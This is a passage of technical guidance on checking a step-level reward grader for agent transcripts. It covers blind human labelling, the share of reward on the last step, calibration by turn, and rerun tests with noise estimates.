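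2. Have two people label two steps from each transcript, one chosen at random and one to which the grader gave an extreme score. They shouldn't see the scores or the outcome. Compare the grader's agreement with that of two simple rules, which are to call every step correct and to copy the outcome onto every step. Report the random steps separately, because the extreme ones don't represent ordinary performance.

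3. Plot the share of reward on the last step against the length of the transcript. If the grader predicts success probabilities, turn them into changes first. The share is the size of the last step's credit divided by the sum of the sizes of all the credits, ignoring signs. In the bug repair it is 0 for the true credits and 100 per cent if the last step takes everything. Mark the turn where the result first becomes visible as well, since the reward may have collapsed onto a passing test instead of the final report.

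4. For a grader that predicts success, plot calibration by position. After turns 5, 10, 20 and 40, group the predictions into low, medium and high, and compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. Use turn numbers instead of fractions of the transcript, because nobody knows the final length during an attempt. If the agent normally succeeds 20 per cent of the time, weight each success by 0.4 and each failure by 1.6 to undo the even sampling.

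5. Choose ten turns with strongly positive scores and ten with strongly negative ones, from points where the environment can be restored. Run 16 continuations after the original action and 16 after fresh choices by the agent. Repeat a few of these tests with the original action in both branches to measure replay noise.

The success rate in a group of 33 transcripts has a standard error of up to 0.09 even before weighting, so a calibration plot will show only large errors. Scoring every turn doesn't add much evidence, because all the turns in one transcript share the same outcome. A well-calibrated grader can also be useless. If 40 per cent of attempts succeed, a grader that predicts 0.40 after every turn is perfectly calibrated but gives no turn any credit. The plot should therefore also show how widely the predictions spread at each position.

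The reruns are too noisy to verify the credit of individual turns either. With 16 continuations per branch, the standard error for one turn can reach 0.18. Averaging over ten turns reduces this to at most about 0.06, not counting replay noise. That is precise enough to tell whether high-scoring turns help more than low-scoring ones.

Problems found in the earlier checks can often be fixed. If the last step receives more than half of the reward in most transcripts, the grader needs retraining or stronger regularisation, and until then it adds little to the outcome reward. Poor calibration at late turns may require new training data from longer attempts.

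A grader that fails the reruns shouldn't be used in training, even if its scores match human labels and predict outcomes well. It fails if the turns it scored strongly positive don't raise the success rate more than the strongly negative ones, by a margin clearly larger than the combined noise. Where the environment can't be restored, the next best test is to compare small training runs on the real scores and on shuffled scores. If the real scores do no better, the grader should be dropped.
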